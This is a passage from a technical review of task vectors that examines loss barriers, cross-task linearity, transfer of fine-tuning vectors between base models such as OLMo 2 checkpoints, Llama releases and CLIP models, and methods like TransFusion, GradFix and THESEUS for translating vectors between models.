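They also measured the accuracy of merged models, which is different from a loss barrier. Long fine-tuning could reduce that accuracy without creating a barrier, for instance if each vector slightly disturbs the other tasks.

### Lines between current language models

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured loss along the lines between base language models and their released variants. The points on such a line are the base plus λτ for λ between 0 and 1, so this tests whether one task vector can be scaled down safely. For the instruct versions of two Qwen2.5 models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the loss on ordinary text fell steadily from the variant to the base, by 0.04 to 0.09 nats in total (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Because the fall was steady, any barrier on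 these lines is at most 0.09 nats.

For Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 billion weights, however, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats above that of the variant. A rise of 7 nats means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 1,100. Their developers made both models from the Qwen2.5 base through a long second stage of pretraining on specialized text. The loss also rose by 2.68 nats for Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary instruct model, mostly because of the last of its 16 blocks.

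These figures need some caution. Wang measures the rise from the variant's loss, not from a weighted average of the losses at both ends. The loss is also oddly high near the base, which is itself a working language model. Wang interpolated the transformer blocks, so if the input and output layers kept the variant's values, the line ended at a hybrid of the two models rather than at the base. The paper's discussion section even describes measuring loss along such interpolation paths as future work.

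A direct comparison of the weights is easier to interpret. For eight instruct models, the average cosine similarity between corresponding blocks of the base and the variant was about 0.99 or higher. For the Coder and Math models, it was between 0.53 and 0.75. Wang also randomly reordered the feed-forward units in one block of a base model, which leaves its function unchanged, and the similarity of those weights to the instruct version fell from about 1 to 0.002. Ordinary post-training therefore seems to keep the units in the same order. A long second pretraining may reorder them, or it may change what they do without moving them.

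*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixes the weights of an Instruct model and a Thinking model, and uses linear mode connectivity to argue that the mixtures should work.

### Arithmetic leaves the line

Connectivity and successful arithmetic concern different points in weight space. With two task vectors, every model that arithmetic can produce has the form

θ_base + aτ₁ + bτ₂

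The line between the two fine-tuned models contains only the points where a and b are non-negative and add up to 1. Adding both vectors with the same coefficient λ gives a point on this line only at λ = ½. Subtracting τ₁ gives a = −λ and b = 0, which is never on the line.

Neyshabur and colleagues extended the line between two fine-tuned models in both directions, as far as θ_base + 2τ₁ − τ₂ and θ_base − τ₁ + 2τ₂. They found that the fine-tuned models lie close to the edge of their basin, which extends only a short way past either model compared with the distance between them. This gives a reason to expect higher loss beyond the two models.

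Addition can succeed despite a barrier. Suppose the network is w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ and the base is (1, 1). The first task uses only x₁, the second uses only x₂, and the right answer in both is 4 times the input. Fine-tuning on the first task gives (2, 1) and fine-tuning on the second gives (1, 2), so the task vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding both in full to the base gives (2, 2), which solves both tasks exactly.

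The midpoint between the fine-tuned models is (1.5, 1.5), which multiplies either input by only 2.25. If the loss is the distance from the right answer for an input of 1, the midpoint has a loss of 1.75 on each task. One fine-tuned model has a loss of 0 on each task and the other has a loss of 3, so a linear change between them would give 1.5 at the midpoint. The barrier is therefore 0.25 on both tasks, but it doesn't affect the sum.

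Conversely, two models can have no barrier between them even though their midpoint is poor at a task. Suppose the loss on that task is 0.1 for the model fine-tuned on it and 3.0 for a model fine-tuned on something else. A midpoint with a loss of 1.5 counts as having no barrier because the average of the two ends is 1.55, but its loss is still much higher than 0.1.

### Features that interpolate when the loss doesn't stay flat

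Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked for a different kind of connection, in the network's internal activations, or features. They took pairs of models fine-tuned from one base on *different* tasks and averaged their weights. At each layer they examined, the features of the averaged model were close to the average of the two models' features, in both direction and length. They call this cross-task linearity. In symbols, with f⁽ˡ⁾ for the features at layer l,

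f⁽ˡ⁾(αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂) ≈ αf⁽ˡ⁾(θ₁) + (1−α)f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₂)

They found this in small image networks, in vision transformers and in T5.

Zhou and colleagues describe such models as connected in their features but not in their loss. Whether the models are connected in their loss depends on the definition. Zhou and colleagues require the loss to stay roughly constant along the line, which it can't do when one end has learned the task and the other hasn't. The sliding-mix barrier allows for unequal ends because it compares the loss at each point with a weighted average of the losses at the two ends. If the outputs interpolated exactly, the usual classification losses could not rise above that average, because they are convex in the outputs (the loss of an average output is at most the average of the losses). Cross-task linearity is therefore a reason to expect no sliding-mix barrier.

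It also applies to operations that leave the line between the trained models. For subtraction, Zhou and colleagues treat the base as the midpoint between the model with λτ added and the model with λτ subtracted. If features also interpolate along this line, subtracting the vector changes them by the same amount as adding it, in the opposite direction. A feature that is 5 in the base and 7 after addition should be 3 after subtraction. Measurements at λ = 0.4 agreed well with this prediction and with a similar formula for adding two vectors.

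They then changed the features directly instead of the weights. They averaged the features of two edited models partway through the network and passed the result through the base's remaining layers. This performed reasonably well on both tasks. Subtracting a task's change in features lowered accuracy on that task but barely changed accuracy on the pretraining task.

Zhou and colleagues also bound the error of the approximation. At the midpoint it is at most about

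h‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² / 8

where h measures how strongly the output curves as the weights change. The original two-weight network, w₂·w₁·x, shows how this works. For an input of 1, the weights (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5) both give 1.5, and their midpoint gives 1.5625. Here h is 1 and the squared distance is 0.5, so the bound is 0.0625, which is exactly the error.

In their experiments, more pretraining made the features closer to linear, as did greater similarity between the pretraining and fine-tuning data. The length of fine-tuning mattered much less. This suggests that the harm Horoi and colleagues found from long fine-tuning has another cause, such as the memorized examples, though the networks in the two studies were quite different.

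Cross-task linearity alone doesn't make addition useful. Zhou and colleagues combine it with a further assumption to derive a formula like the one for weight disentanglement, but linearity doesn't confine each vector's effect to its own task, so two vectors could have perfectly additive effects and still cancel each other.

### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists two settings where researchers commonly find linear connectivity: when models share the early part of training, and when they are aligned by symmetry. Alignment can work for models with different starting weights, so connectivity doesn't strictly require a common base. The table gives the status of each condition, counting addition as successful if the combined model does all its tasks well.

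| Condition | For linear connectivity | For adding task vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Identical starting weights | Not sufficient, and not necessary after alignment | Not sufficient |
| Pretrained starting weights | Very helpful, not sufficient | Very helpful, not sufficient |
| No barrier between the fine-tuned models | (the same thing) | Necessary at the midpoint for averaging two models, otherwise neither necessary nor sufficient |
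| Outputs that interpolate linearly | Sufficient if exact and the loss is convex | Helpful, not sufficient |
| Moderate learning rate | Helpful | Helpful, especially if all the vectors use similar settings |
| Moderate training length | Unclear | Often helpful, depending on the merging method |

Adding task vectors doesn't strictly require pretrained starting weights either. The proof by Li and colleagues starts from small random weights, but it relies on inputs that already separate the tasks.

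## What happens when a task vector is added to a different base model?

Naive transfer takes a task vector made on one base model, A, and adds it to another, B, changing only its scale (θ_B + λτ_A). The two models need the same architecture, and the results depend heavily on how closely related they are.

Base models differ in how well they already do a task, so a raw score doesn't show how well a transfer worked. It is more useful to compare the score with B's accuracy alone and with B's accuracy after its own fine-tuning. If B scores 60 percent alone, 70 with the transferred vector and 80 after its own fine-tuning, the vector gives half the gain from fine-tuning.

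### Checkpoints of one training run

The most closely related base models are snapshots of a single model during pretraining. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025), Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues used five public checkpoints of the language model OLMo 2 7B. M1, M2 and M3 come from 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps into general pretraining, which ends at M3. M4 and M5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a second stage, called mid-training, which uses higher-quality text with more science and mathematics. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting task vector, with λ = 1, to each of the other checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

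| Vector added | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From M1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From M2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From M3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From M4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From M5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

M5 scores slightly higher with M4's vector than after its own fine-tuning. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a difference of one or two points could be chance, but M4's vector at least matches direct training. Under the strict exact-base reading, a vector should fail even on the same model after a little more pretraining, but M4's vector works on M5. M1's vector, made from the same examples, lowers M5's score from 65.5 to 19.6 percent.

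The table is also asymmetric. M3's vector raises M4 from 64.5 to 68.6 percent, but M4's vector does nothing for M3 (24.4 to 22.6). The distance between two sets of weights is the same in both directions, and so is any loss barrier between them, so neither can explain this alone. Some algebra helps:

θ₄ + τ₃ = (θ₃ + τ₃) + (θ₄ − θ₃)

θ₃ + τ₄ = (θ₄ + τ₄) − (θ₄ − θ₃)

The last bracket in each line is the change that mid-training made to the weights. Moving a vector forward is therefore the same as adding two task vectors to the older base, with mid-training as the second task. Moving a vector backward subtracts the mid-training change from the fine-tuned newer model. Mid-training had raised GSM8K accuracy by 40 points, so a low score after subtracting it is expected. M4's vector may also contain less of what M3 lacks, because M4 could already do much of the mathematics before fine-tuning.

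Lin and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of a transferred vector, and that transfer works best between models that are close together and linearly connected. However, they did not measure loss barriers. They inferred the connectivity from the accuracies, mainly because vectors help when transferred among M1, M2 and M3 or between M4 and M5, but mostly don't help when transferred from one group to the other. A barrier between the groups could cause this pattern, but it is circular to infer the barrier from the pattern and then use it to explain the pattern.

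The grouping is less clear on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Every foreign vector made M1 and M2 worse, including those from their own group. M4 and M5 still improved with each other's vectors, and M5 rose from 16.6 to 34.2 percent with M4's, compared with 33.0 after its own fine-tuning. M1's vector raised M4 from 11.6 to 19.2 percent, even though it cut M4's GSM8K score by more than half. The prompts may explain this difference. Lin and colleagues gave the models eight worked examples for GSM8K and none for MATH500, so a base model could do badly on MATH500 partly because its answers weren't in the expected form, which even a poorly matched vector might correct.

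Another experiment in the same paper is evidence against a barrier at the start of mid-training. Lin and colleagues took the vectors from OLMo 2's official post-training, which covers much more than mathematics, and added them to earlier checkpoints. The vector for the final instruct model raised M3 from 15.7 to 68.3 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum length. The same post-training gave the released base an equal gain of 52.6 points (23.0 to 75.6). On GSM8K, M3 gained 15.8 points and the released base 18.1. These vectors worked when moved backward across the same boundary where the mathematics vectors from M4 and M5 had produced no improvement. A barrier or change of coordinates that stopped the mathematics vectors should have stopped these too.

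The target checkpoint can be too early in training for the vector to help. On M0, a checkpoint that did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, the same vector raised IFEval only from 12.2 to 13.3 percent and lowered MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 25.0 to 1.4 percent. A score so far below guessing suggests that the model had stopped giving readable answers.

A model that scores poorly right after a task vector is added can still fine-tune well. M5 scored 19.6 percent after Lin and colleagues added M1's vector, but fine-tuning raised it to 78.6 percent, slightly above the 75.5 percent it reached when fine-tuned without the vector. Training was also faster from such starting points. It is hard to tell how much the vector helped, because the combined model had in effect benefited from two rounds of fine-tuning. Fairer comparisons would be M5 fine-tuned for twice as long,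 or M5 fine-tuned after adding a random vector of the same length.

### Successive releases

Few developers publish checkpoints, but many release a new version of a base model every few months. Reusing an old task vector would save them from repeating the fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues took the instruction vectors of Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and added each one to the other base model, again with λ = 1. In the table, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH is the larger collection from which MATH500 comes.

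| Base | Instruction vector | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | None | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.0 | Its own | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.0 | From 3.1 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | From 3.0 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Its own | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 |

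Adding Llama 3.0's vector to the Llama 3.1 base produces a model that follows instructions at least as well as Meta's own instruct version. The two vectors differ most on MATH, so that column is more informative. Changing the vector moves the MATH score by 16 to 20 points, while changing the base moves it by 1 to 6. Llama 3.1's post-training evidently improved mathematical ability more than Llama 3.0's did, and most of that gain transfers with the vector.

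Cao, Wu and colleagues at Meta found much the same with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights (*ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, 2025). When they added the old instruct model's task vector to the 70B Llama 3.1 base model, the result reached about 95 percent of the official instruct model's average performance. The shortfall is mostly whatever the newer post-training added, since the vector carries only the older post-training. On MATH, the combined model scored 49.8 percent, almost the same as the old instruct model (50.0) and well below the new one (66.2). On API-Bank, a test of using software tools, the 8B version scored 51.9, against 48.9 for the old instruct model and 82.1 for the new one.

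Meta made both instruct models, though, partly from the same data, and Cao and colleagues found that the two instruction vectors point in noticeably similar directions. Adding the old vector is therefore somewhat like adding the new base's own. Vectors from other developers make a better test. Cao and colleagues took the vector of Bio-Medical-Llama, a public medical model built on Llama 3 8B, and added it to Llama 3.1. The original medical model averages 93.0 percent on six medical tests, the transferred version 89.8, and Llama 3's ordinary instruct model 77.5, so the transferred version kept about four fifths of the medical model's lead over the instruct model.

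In a similar test with languages, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting vector to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Accuracy on a Turkish version of MMLU rose from 27.7 to 43.2 percent, the same as the fine-tuned 3.0 model. For Sinhala, accuracy fell slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3 percent. Llama 3.1 Instruct already did better in Sinhala than the fine-tuned 3.0 model (29.0 percent), so the vector had little improvement to transfer.

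It would help to know how closely the two Llama bases are related, but neither study relies on a comparison of their weights. The bases probably share an origin, because their instruction vectors point in similar directions. In models with unrelated coordinates, two such vectors should be nearly orthogonal even if the training data were identical. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct method, a statistical test of whether two models began from independent random weights. The test correctly identified every related pair among 21 public models. It can establish common descent, but it does not measure how far two related models have drifted apart. The Llama swaps therefore show that transfer between releases can work, but not how different the bases can be before it fails.

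In one experiment, Cao and colleagues created the second base model themselves, so its relationship to the first is known. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document that was not in its training data, then added the original instruction vector. The resulting model correctly answered 76.7 percent of 60 questions about the document, while the ordinary instruct model answered none correctly. General abilities were mostly preserved, though less well in the smaller model. The 8B version rose from 71.5 to 73.9 percent on IFEval but fell from 69.5 to 60.4 on HumanEval, a programming test, where the 70B version lost only about a point.

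Cao and colleagues also propose a rule for predicting the result of a transfer. If s stands for a model's score on some test, then

s(θ_B + τ_A) ≈ s(θ_B) + s(θ_A + τ_A) − s(θ_A)

so the vector should add as many points on the new base as on the old one. Across more than 500 measurements for each model size, the rule explained over 99 percent of the variation. This is a weaker test than it sounds. When two bases have similar scores, s(θ_B) and s(θ_A) nearly cancel, and the rule then predicts only that the new model will score like the old instruct model.

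The OLMo checkpoints are a harder test of the rule. It predicts the IFEval score exactly when the official post-training vector is added to M3. When M3's mathematics vector is added to M4, the rule predicts a GSM8K score of 100.5 percent, which is impossible, and the actual score is 68.6 percent. For M1's vector added to M5, it predicts 97.4 percent, and the actual score is 19.6 percent.

### Separately pretrained models

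Simply adding a task vector to a base model from a separate pretraining run fails. In a 2025 study of moving task vectors to new model releases, Rinaldi and colleagues used two CLIP models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture. One was pretrained on CommonPool, a large collection of captioned images, and the other on DataComp, a more carefully selected collection. They fine-tuned the CommonPool model on four image tasks and added each task vector to the DataComp model with λ = 1.

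A later study, *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, moved task vectors from a model pretrained on DataComp to one pretrained on a different dataset, LAION-2B, and chose λ using validation data. The table shows percent accuracy on satellite images (EuroSAT), house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB) and textures (DTD).

| Task | DataComp base | With vector, λ = 1 | LAION-2B base | With vector, λ chosen | LAION-2B base after its own fine-tuning |
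|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 49.0 | 41.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 98.7 |
| SVHN | 46.0 | 24.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 97.5 |
| GTSRB | 43.4 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 98.7 |
| DTD | 47.5 | 47.4 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 83.2 |

With λ = 1, the vectors failed at their own tasks and also damaged the model's general performance. The SVHN and EuroSAT vectors each lowered the DataComp model's score by about 16 points on the control, ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects. Such vectors do much less damage to the base model they came from. In the later study, fine-tuning on any of five tasks lowered the source model's score on the same control by only 1 to 4 points.

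When λ is chosen on validation data, adding the vectors no longer lowers accuracy, but it barely improves it. Average accuracy over five tasks rose from 54.4 to 54.8 percent with ViT-B/16 and from 58.5 to 59.0 percent with the larger ViT-L/14. Fine-tuning the target models directly gave about 95 percent for both, so the vectors provided roughly 1 percent of the gain from fine-tuning.

The same paper reports a failure with text models. Moving vectors for five language tasks from T5v1.1 to FLAN-T5, which its developers also trained to follow instructions, lowered the average score from 43.5 to 42.1 percent. Direct fine-tuning gave 89.4 percent. This result is hard to interpret. FLAN-T5 is, by most accounts, a further-trained version of T5v1.1, in which case naive transfer failed here even between related models. But the unmodified FLAN-T5 scored at about the level of guessing on all five tasks,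 which is strange for a model with that training. Perhaps the test set-up hid the model's abilities, in which case it might also have hidden the benefit of a useful vector.

A task vector can't be added directly to a base model of a different width, because it has the wrong number of entries. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) pads the vector with zeros as its simple baseline, but there is no reason to think the entries then line up with units that do the same job in both models.

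### How the choice of λ can hide harm

The two CLIP studies seem to differ on whether adding a task vector from a different base model is harmful or just doesn't help. The studies used different base models, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but the choice of λ could produce it even if the base models were the same.

With the base (1, 3), the two-weight network outputs 3 for an input of 1, when the right answer is 2.25. Adding the task vector (0.125, 0.125), which was made on the base (1, 1), raises the output further above 2.25.

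| λ | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 3.03 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.52 | 1.27 |

The best positive λ in this table is 0.05, which gives an error of 0.78, almost the same as the base's 0.75. The vector looks harmless because such a small λ nearly removes it. Choosing λ on validation data nearly guarantees a result close to or better than the base's, if the candidates include a small enough value. The later CLIP study lists the values of λ chosen for its own method but not for naive transfer, so it is unclear how much of each vector remained in naive transfer.

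Another experiment in that study suggests that the harm remained. It added vectors for one task from five differently pretrained source models together to the same target. The average over the five tasks fell from 54.4 to 39.6 percent, and to 9.6 percent when the vectors were combined with TIES instead.

A more flexible choice of λ doesn't always help. Rinaldi and colleagues also learned a separate coefficient for every layer, using ten labelled images per class. This turned the drop in accuracy on EuroSAT into a gain of 7.9 points and the drop on GTSRB into a gain of 4.7, though the labelled images must account for some of the improvement. On SVHN, accuracy still fell by 16.0 points, which setting every coefficient to zero would have avoided.

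The opposite mistake is to conclude that a vector is harmful when λ is merely too large. Even on a vector's own base, too large a λ can hurt performance. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) scaled up an instruction vector and saw IFEval accuracy fall from 75.4 percent at λ = 1.1 to 10.3 percent at λ = 2. Cao and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 1.5 for the Llama 3 vector on the Llama 3.1 base and found a broad plateau, usually peaking near 1, so the vector needed little or no rescaling for the new base. Lin and colleagues used only λ = 1 for the OLMo checkpoints, so the table can't rule out that M1's vector would help M5 at a smaller value such as λ = 0.2.

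Reporting the whole curve of accuracy against λ would distinguish these cases. If accuracy rises from λ = 0 and then falls, the vector points in a useful direction but is too long. If accuracy falls from the start, the direction is wrong for that base. A vector unrelated to the task would probably leave accuracy flat near λ = 0 and then lower it as λ grows.

### Distance, strength or coordinates

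Transfer might fail because the two base models are too far apart, because the target model is too weak to use the vector, or because weights at the same position have different functions in the two models.

The broad pattern is consistent with transfer weakening as the distance between base models grows. Transfer can match direct fine-tuning between neighbouring checkpoints, but it achieves almost nothing between separately pretrained models. This is expected because a vector's effect depends on the base's gradients, which change as the weights move. But distance can't explain the asymmetry between M3 and M4. It also can't explain why the official post-training vector works on M3 when the mathematics vectors from M4 and M5 don't, unless some vectors work across greater distances than others, which seems plausible. Learning to follow instructions may depend mostly on abilities that M3 already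 had, whereas the mathematics vectors from M4 and M5 may build on what mid-training had just taught.

The strength of the target explains the asymmetry better, and it also explains the failure on M0, but it doesn't fit other results well. M5, the strongest OLMo checkpoint, started 41 points ahead of M3, yet adding M1's or M2's vector leaves it with a lower score than M3 gets from the same vector. The LAION-2B model gained nothing, although it was stronger than the model its vector came from, with 79.8 percent on ImageNet-R against 68.8. Some vectors may need a strong target, but a strong target isn't enough to make a vector work.

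Misaligned coordinates are the most likely cause of the CLIP failures. When Rinaldi and colleagues reordered the SVHN vector before adding it, a loss of 22.0 points became a gain of 3.6, still far less than fine-tuning achieves. Misalignment is a less convincing explanation within the OLMo run, where the official vector kept most of its effect when moved from the end of training back to M3.

Existing experiments can't separate the three causes, because bases that are further apart usually also differ in strength and coordinates. To control for distance, one could continue training two copies of M3, one on text rich in mathematics and one on text with none, until both had moved equally far from M3. The copies would then differ in mathematical strength but not in distance. Adding M3's mathematics vector to each, over a range of λ, would show whether strength matters. To test distance, one could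 train more copies of M3 on ordinary text for different lengths of time and compare those with equal GSM8K scores.

Reordering a target's units to match M3 as closely as possible changes none of its outputs, so its strength stays the same. If the vector works better afterwards, misaligned coordinates were part of the problem. Distance would have to be measured after this matching, since shuffling a model's units moves its weights a long way without changing what it computes. A shuffled copy of M3 would provide a check, because the vector should fail on it at first and work perfectly once the units are back in order. Fine-tuning each target directly would give an upper limit, and adding a random vector of the same length in every layer would give a lower one.

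## Can a task vector be translated for another base model?

Separately pretrained models usually differ by more than a symmetry, so a task vector can be translated between them only approximately. The methods researchers have tried differ mainly in how much they measure in the target model. Below, A is the source base, B is the target base, and τ_A is the vector to convert.

The first attempt converted whole training runs. Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, assumed that each step of one run matches the corresponding step of another after some reordering P of the units. The second run doesn't exist yet, so the algorithm looks for the reordering that best matches the two networks' gradients along the way. The weights it ends with are

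θ₂,start + P(θ₁,end − θ₁,start)

which is a reordered task vector added to a different starting point. Chijiwa proved that the gradients match at the start of training for very wide two-layer networks with random weights. In modern architectures, the assumption held only weakly and seemed to break down after some hundreds of steps. The transferred networks still had some accuracy before any training of their own, and they trained faster afterwards. When the source had started from weights that generalize poorly and the target from better ones, the result generalized more like the target.

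### Reordering with weights alone

TransFusion, a 2025 method by Rinaldi and colleagues, needs no data. It finds a reordering π that makes A's weights resemble B's and applies it to the task vector:

θ_new = θ_B + λπ(τ_A)

For feed-forward layers, it uses the weight matching of Git Re-Basin. In attention layers, it pairs whole heads first, to avoid mixing units from different heads. The distance between head i of B and head j of A is

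d_ij = ‖s_i − s_j‖

where s is the list of a matrix's singular values. TransFusion adds up this distance over the query, key and value matrices and picks the pairing of heads with the smallest total. Singular values suit the purpose because they don't depend on the order of the rows or columns. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, and so does the one with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0). The measure is coarse, though, since two heads with quite different jobs can have the same singular values.

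Next, TransFusion reorders the units within each pair of heads, choosing the order that makes the two sets of weights most similar. The last complication is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input x to its output z. If the conversion has put the input in order P_in and the output in order P_out, the sum combines the wrong units. TransFusion corrects this by inserting the reordering P_out P_inᵀ on the path that carries x:

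P_out z + (P_out P_inᵀ) P_in x = P_out (z + x)

An ordinary transformer has no such step on that path. So unless all the reorderings happen to agree, the converted copy of A computes A's function only with these extra steps added, and B, which receives the vector, doesn't have them.

Rinaldi and colleagues moved task vectors from the CommonPool CLIP model to the DataComp one with λ = 1. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points on satellite images (EuroSAT), 3.6 on house numbers, 1.1 on traffic signs and 0.2 on textures, while accuracy on the ImageNet-R control fell by less than half a point each time. With Git Re-Basin's usual matching, accuracy rose by less than a point on three of the tasks and fell by 0.9 points on textures. When the attention heads were left in their original order instead of being paired, the gain on house numbers was only 0.2 points. With a separate coefficient for each layer, learned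 from ten labelled images per class, the gains grew to 10.0 points on satellite images and 10.5 on house numbers.

These gains are much smaller than those from fine-tuning, probably because a reordering can't reproduce the rotations that Theus and colleagues needed to align separately trained transformers.

### Keeping the entries with the right sign

GradFix, the method in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, makes no attempt to find where each entry belongs. It leaves the entries of τ_A in place and deletes those that would push B in the wrong direction. If g is the gradient of the task's loss at B, the rule is

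m_i = 1 if sign(τ_A,i) = −sign(g_i), and 0 otherwise

θ_new = θ_B + λ(m ⊙ τ_A)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. To first order, the loss on B then changes by

−λ Σ m_i |g_i| |τ_A,i|

which can't be positive, so a short enough step never raises the loss. The same holds for any vector, even a random one, because the mask removes every entry with the wrong sign.

Computing g exactly would require the full training set, and someone who has that could simply fine-tune B. GradFix instead computes a gradient for each of a few labelled examples and lets them vote on the sign of each entry. If a single example gives the right sign with probability p, the majority of N examples is right with probability at least

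1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

This guarantee is weak for small samples. With p = 0.6, it is 95 percent for 150 examples but only 18 percent for ten, which is below the 50 percent chance of a coin toss.

In practice the method works much better than that. When task vectors were moved from the DataComp CLIP model to the LAION-2B one, a single labelled example per class raised the average over five tasks from 54.5 to 64.5 percent, compared with 94.7 for fine-tuning B directly. Five examples per class gave 67.6 percent, twenty gave 68.2, and fifty gave no more, so noise in the votes can't be the main limit. A more likely limit is that the gradient at the base shows only how fine-tuning begins, and many weights may later end up on the other side of their starting value.

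The guarantee also covers only short steps. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* reports GradFix scores of 54.5 percent at λ = 1 and 36.1 percent at λ = 2. GradFix's best values of λ on the five image tasks were between 0.2 and 0.7.

### Rotating the vector

THESEUS, the method introduced in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, runs both bases on the same inputs, without labels, and uses their activations to find a rotation. For one linear layer, let X_A hold the inputs that the layer receives in A, with one row per token, and let X_B hold those in B. THESEUS solves

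minimize ‖X_A R_in − X_B‖², subject to R_in R_inᵀ = I

Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of X_Aᵀ X_B is UΣVᵀ, then R_in = UVᵀ. A second matrix, R_out, aligns the layer's outputs Y_A and Y_B in the same way. The converted vector is

τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in

In effect, this converts B's activations to A's coordinates, applies A's update, and converts the result back. The aim is to preserve the matrix X τᵀ Yᵀ, which measures how far the change at each token points along the original output at every other token. If the rotations aligned the activations perfectly, this matrix would be the same in both models.

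The rule works for the small networks A and B from the discussion of symmetries. Their hidden units have the values (x₁, x₂) in A and (x₂, x₁) in B, so R_in swaps the two coordinates. It turns the vector (2, 0) into (0, 2), which is the correct vector for B. The rule fails for the network whose first unit is ten times as large. The correct vector there is (0.2, 0), which no rotation can produce from (2, 0) because rotations don't change a vector's length.

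When the two models have different widths, R_in and R_out are rectangular. One experiment moved vectors from a ViT-B/16 model to a wider variant with different pretraining data. Average accuracy on eight tasks rose from 58.8 to 64.6 percent with one batch of 32 images per task, and to 69.5 percent with 50 batches. Direct fine-tuning reached 90.4 percent.

The same experiment included a control, a random vector sent through the same rotations. With one batch, the random vector gained 0.4 points and the real task vector gained 5.8, so the rotations don't supply the knowledge of the task. They come from unlabelled images. Labelled validation data were used to choose λ, but a single number can't teach a model to read house numbers.

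Son and colleagues use the same conversion rule in their method, BiCo, but compute R_out from gradients. Their reason is the formula for how a task vector forms, as a sum of products of output gradients g_t and inputs x_t. Rotating each factor and then adding up gives

−Σ η_t (g_t R_out)ᵀ (x_t R_in) = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in

The gradients and inputs from A's fine-tuning are no longer available, so BiCo estimates both rotations from the unmodified base models. It needs labelled examples because computing the gradients requires the correct answers.

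Son and colleagues also measured how differently the two bases represent the same images. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among a set of inputs in one model with those in the other. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change CKA. CKA between the two CLIP models was high, but the cosine similarity of their raw activations was extremely low and rose substantially after the rotation. This is good evidence that misaligned coordinates explain much of the failure of naive transfer between these models.

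A weight matrix has separate coordinate systems for its inputs and outputs, and both need to be aligned. With 100 calibration images, aligning only the inputs gave 61.2 percent, slightly below the unmodified base model's 62.2. Aligning only the outputs gave 70.5 percent, and aligning both gave 79.7.

Two papers tested most of these methods on the same pair of base models, transferring task vectors from DataComp to LAION-2B. The table shows average accuracy (%) on eight image tasks. Methods that need data use one example per class.

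| Method | What it uses besides the weights | *Transporting Task Vectors* | Son and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified target | – | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Naive transfer | – | 60.6 | 54.2 |
| TransFusion | nothing | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| GradFix | gradient signs, with labels | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| THESEUS | activations | 71.4 | 67.6 |
| BiCo | activations and gradients, with labels | – | 75.5 |
| Target's own fine-tuning | full training set | 92.3 | 92.9 |

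In these papers, a little data helps far more than comparing weights, but the results conflict on whether THESEUS beats GradFix. BiCo leads in measurements from the paper that introduced it. With five examples per class, it reached 80.0 percent, recovering more than half of the gain from fine-tuning.

A rotation can also be learned directly. Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, convert each layer's update to Uᵀ τ_A U. They train U to lower the task loss, with a penalty that keeps U close to a rotation. They used 100 labelled images per dataset and moved vectors between two CLIP-style models with different pretraining data. Average accuracy was 51.5 percent with naive transfer and 71.9 percent with the learned rotations.

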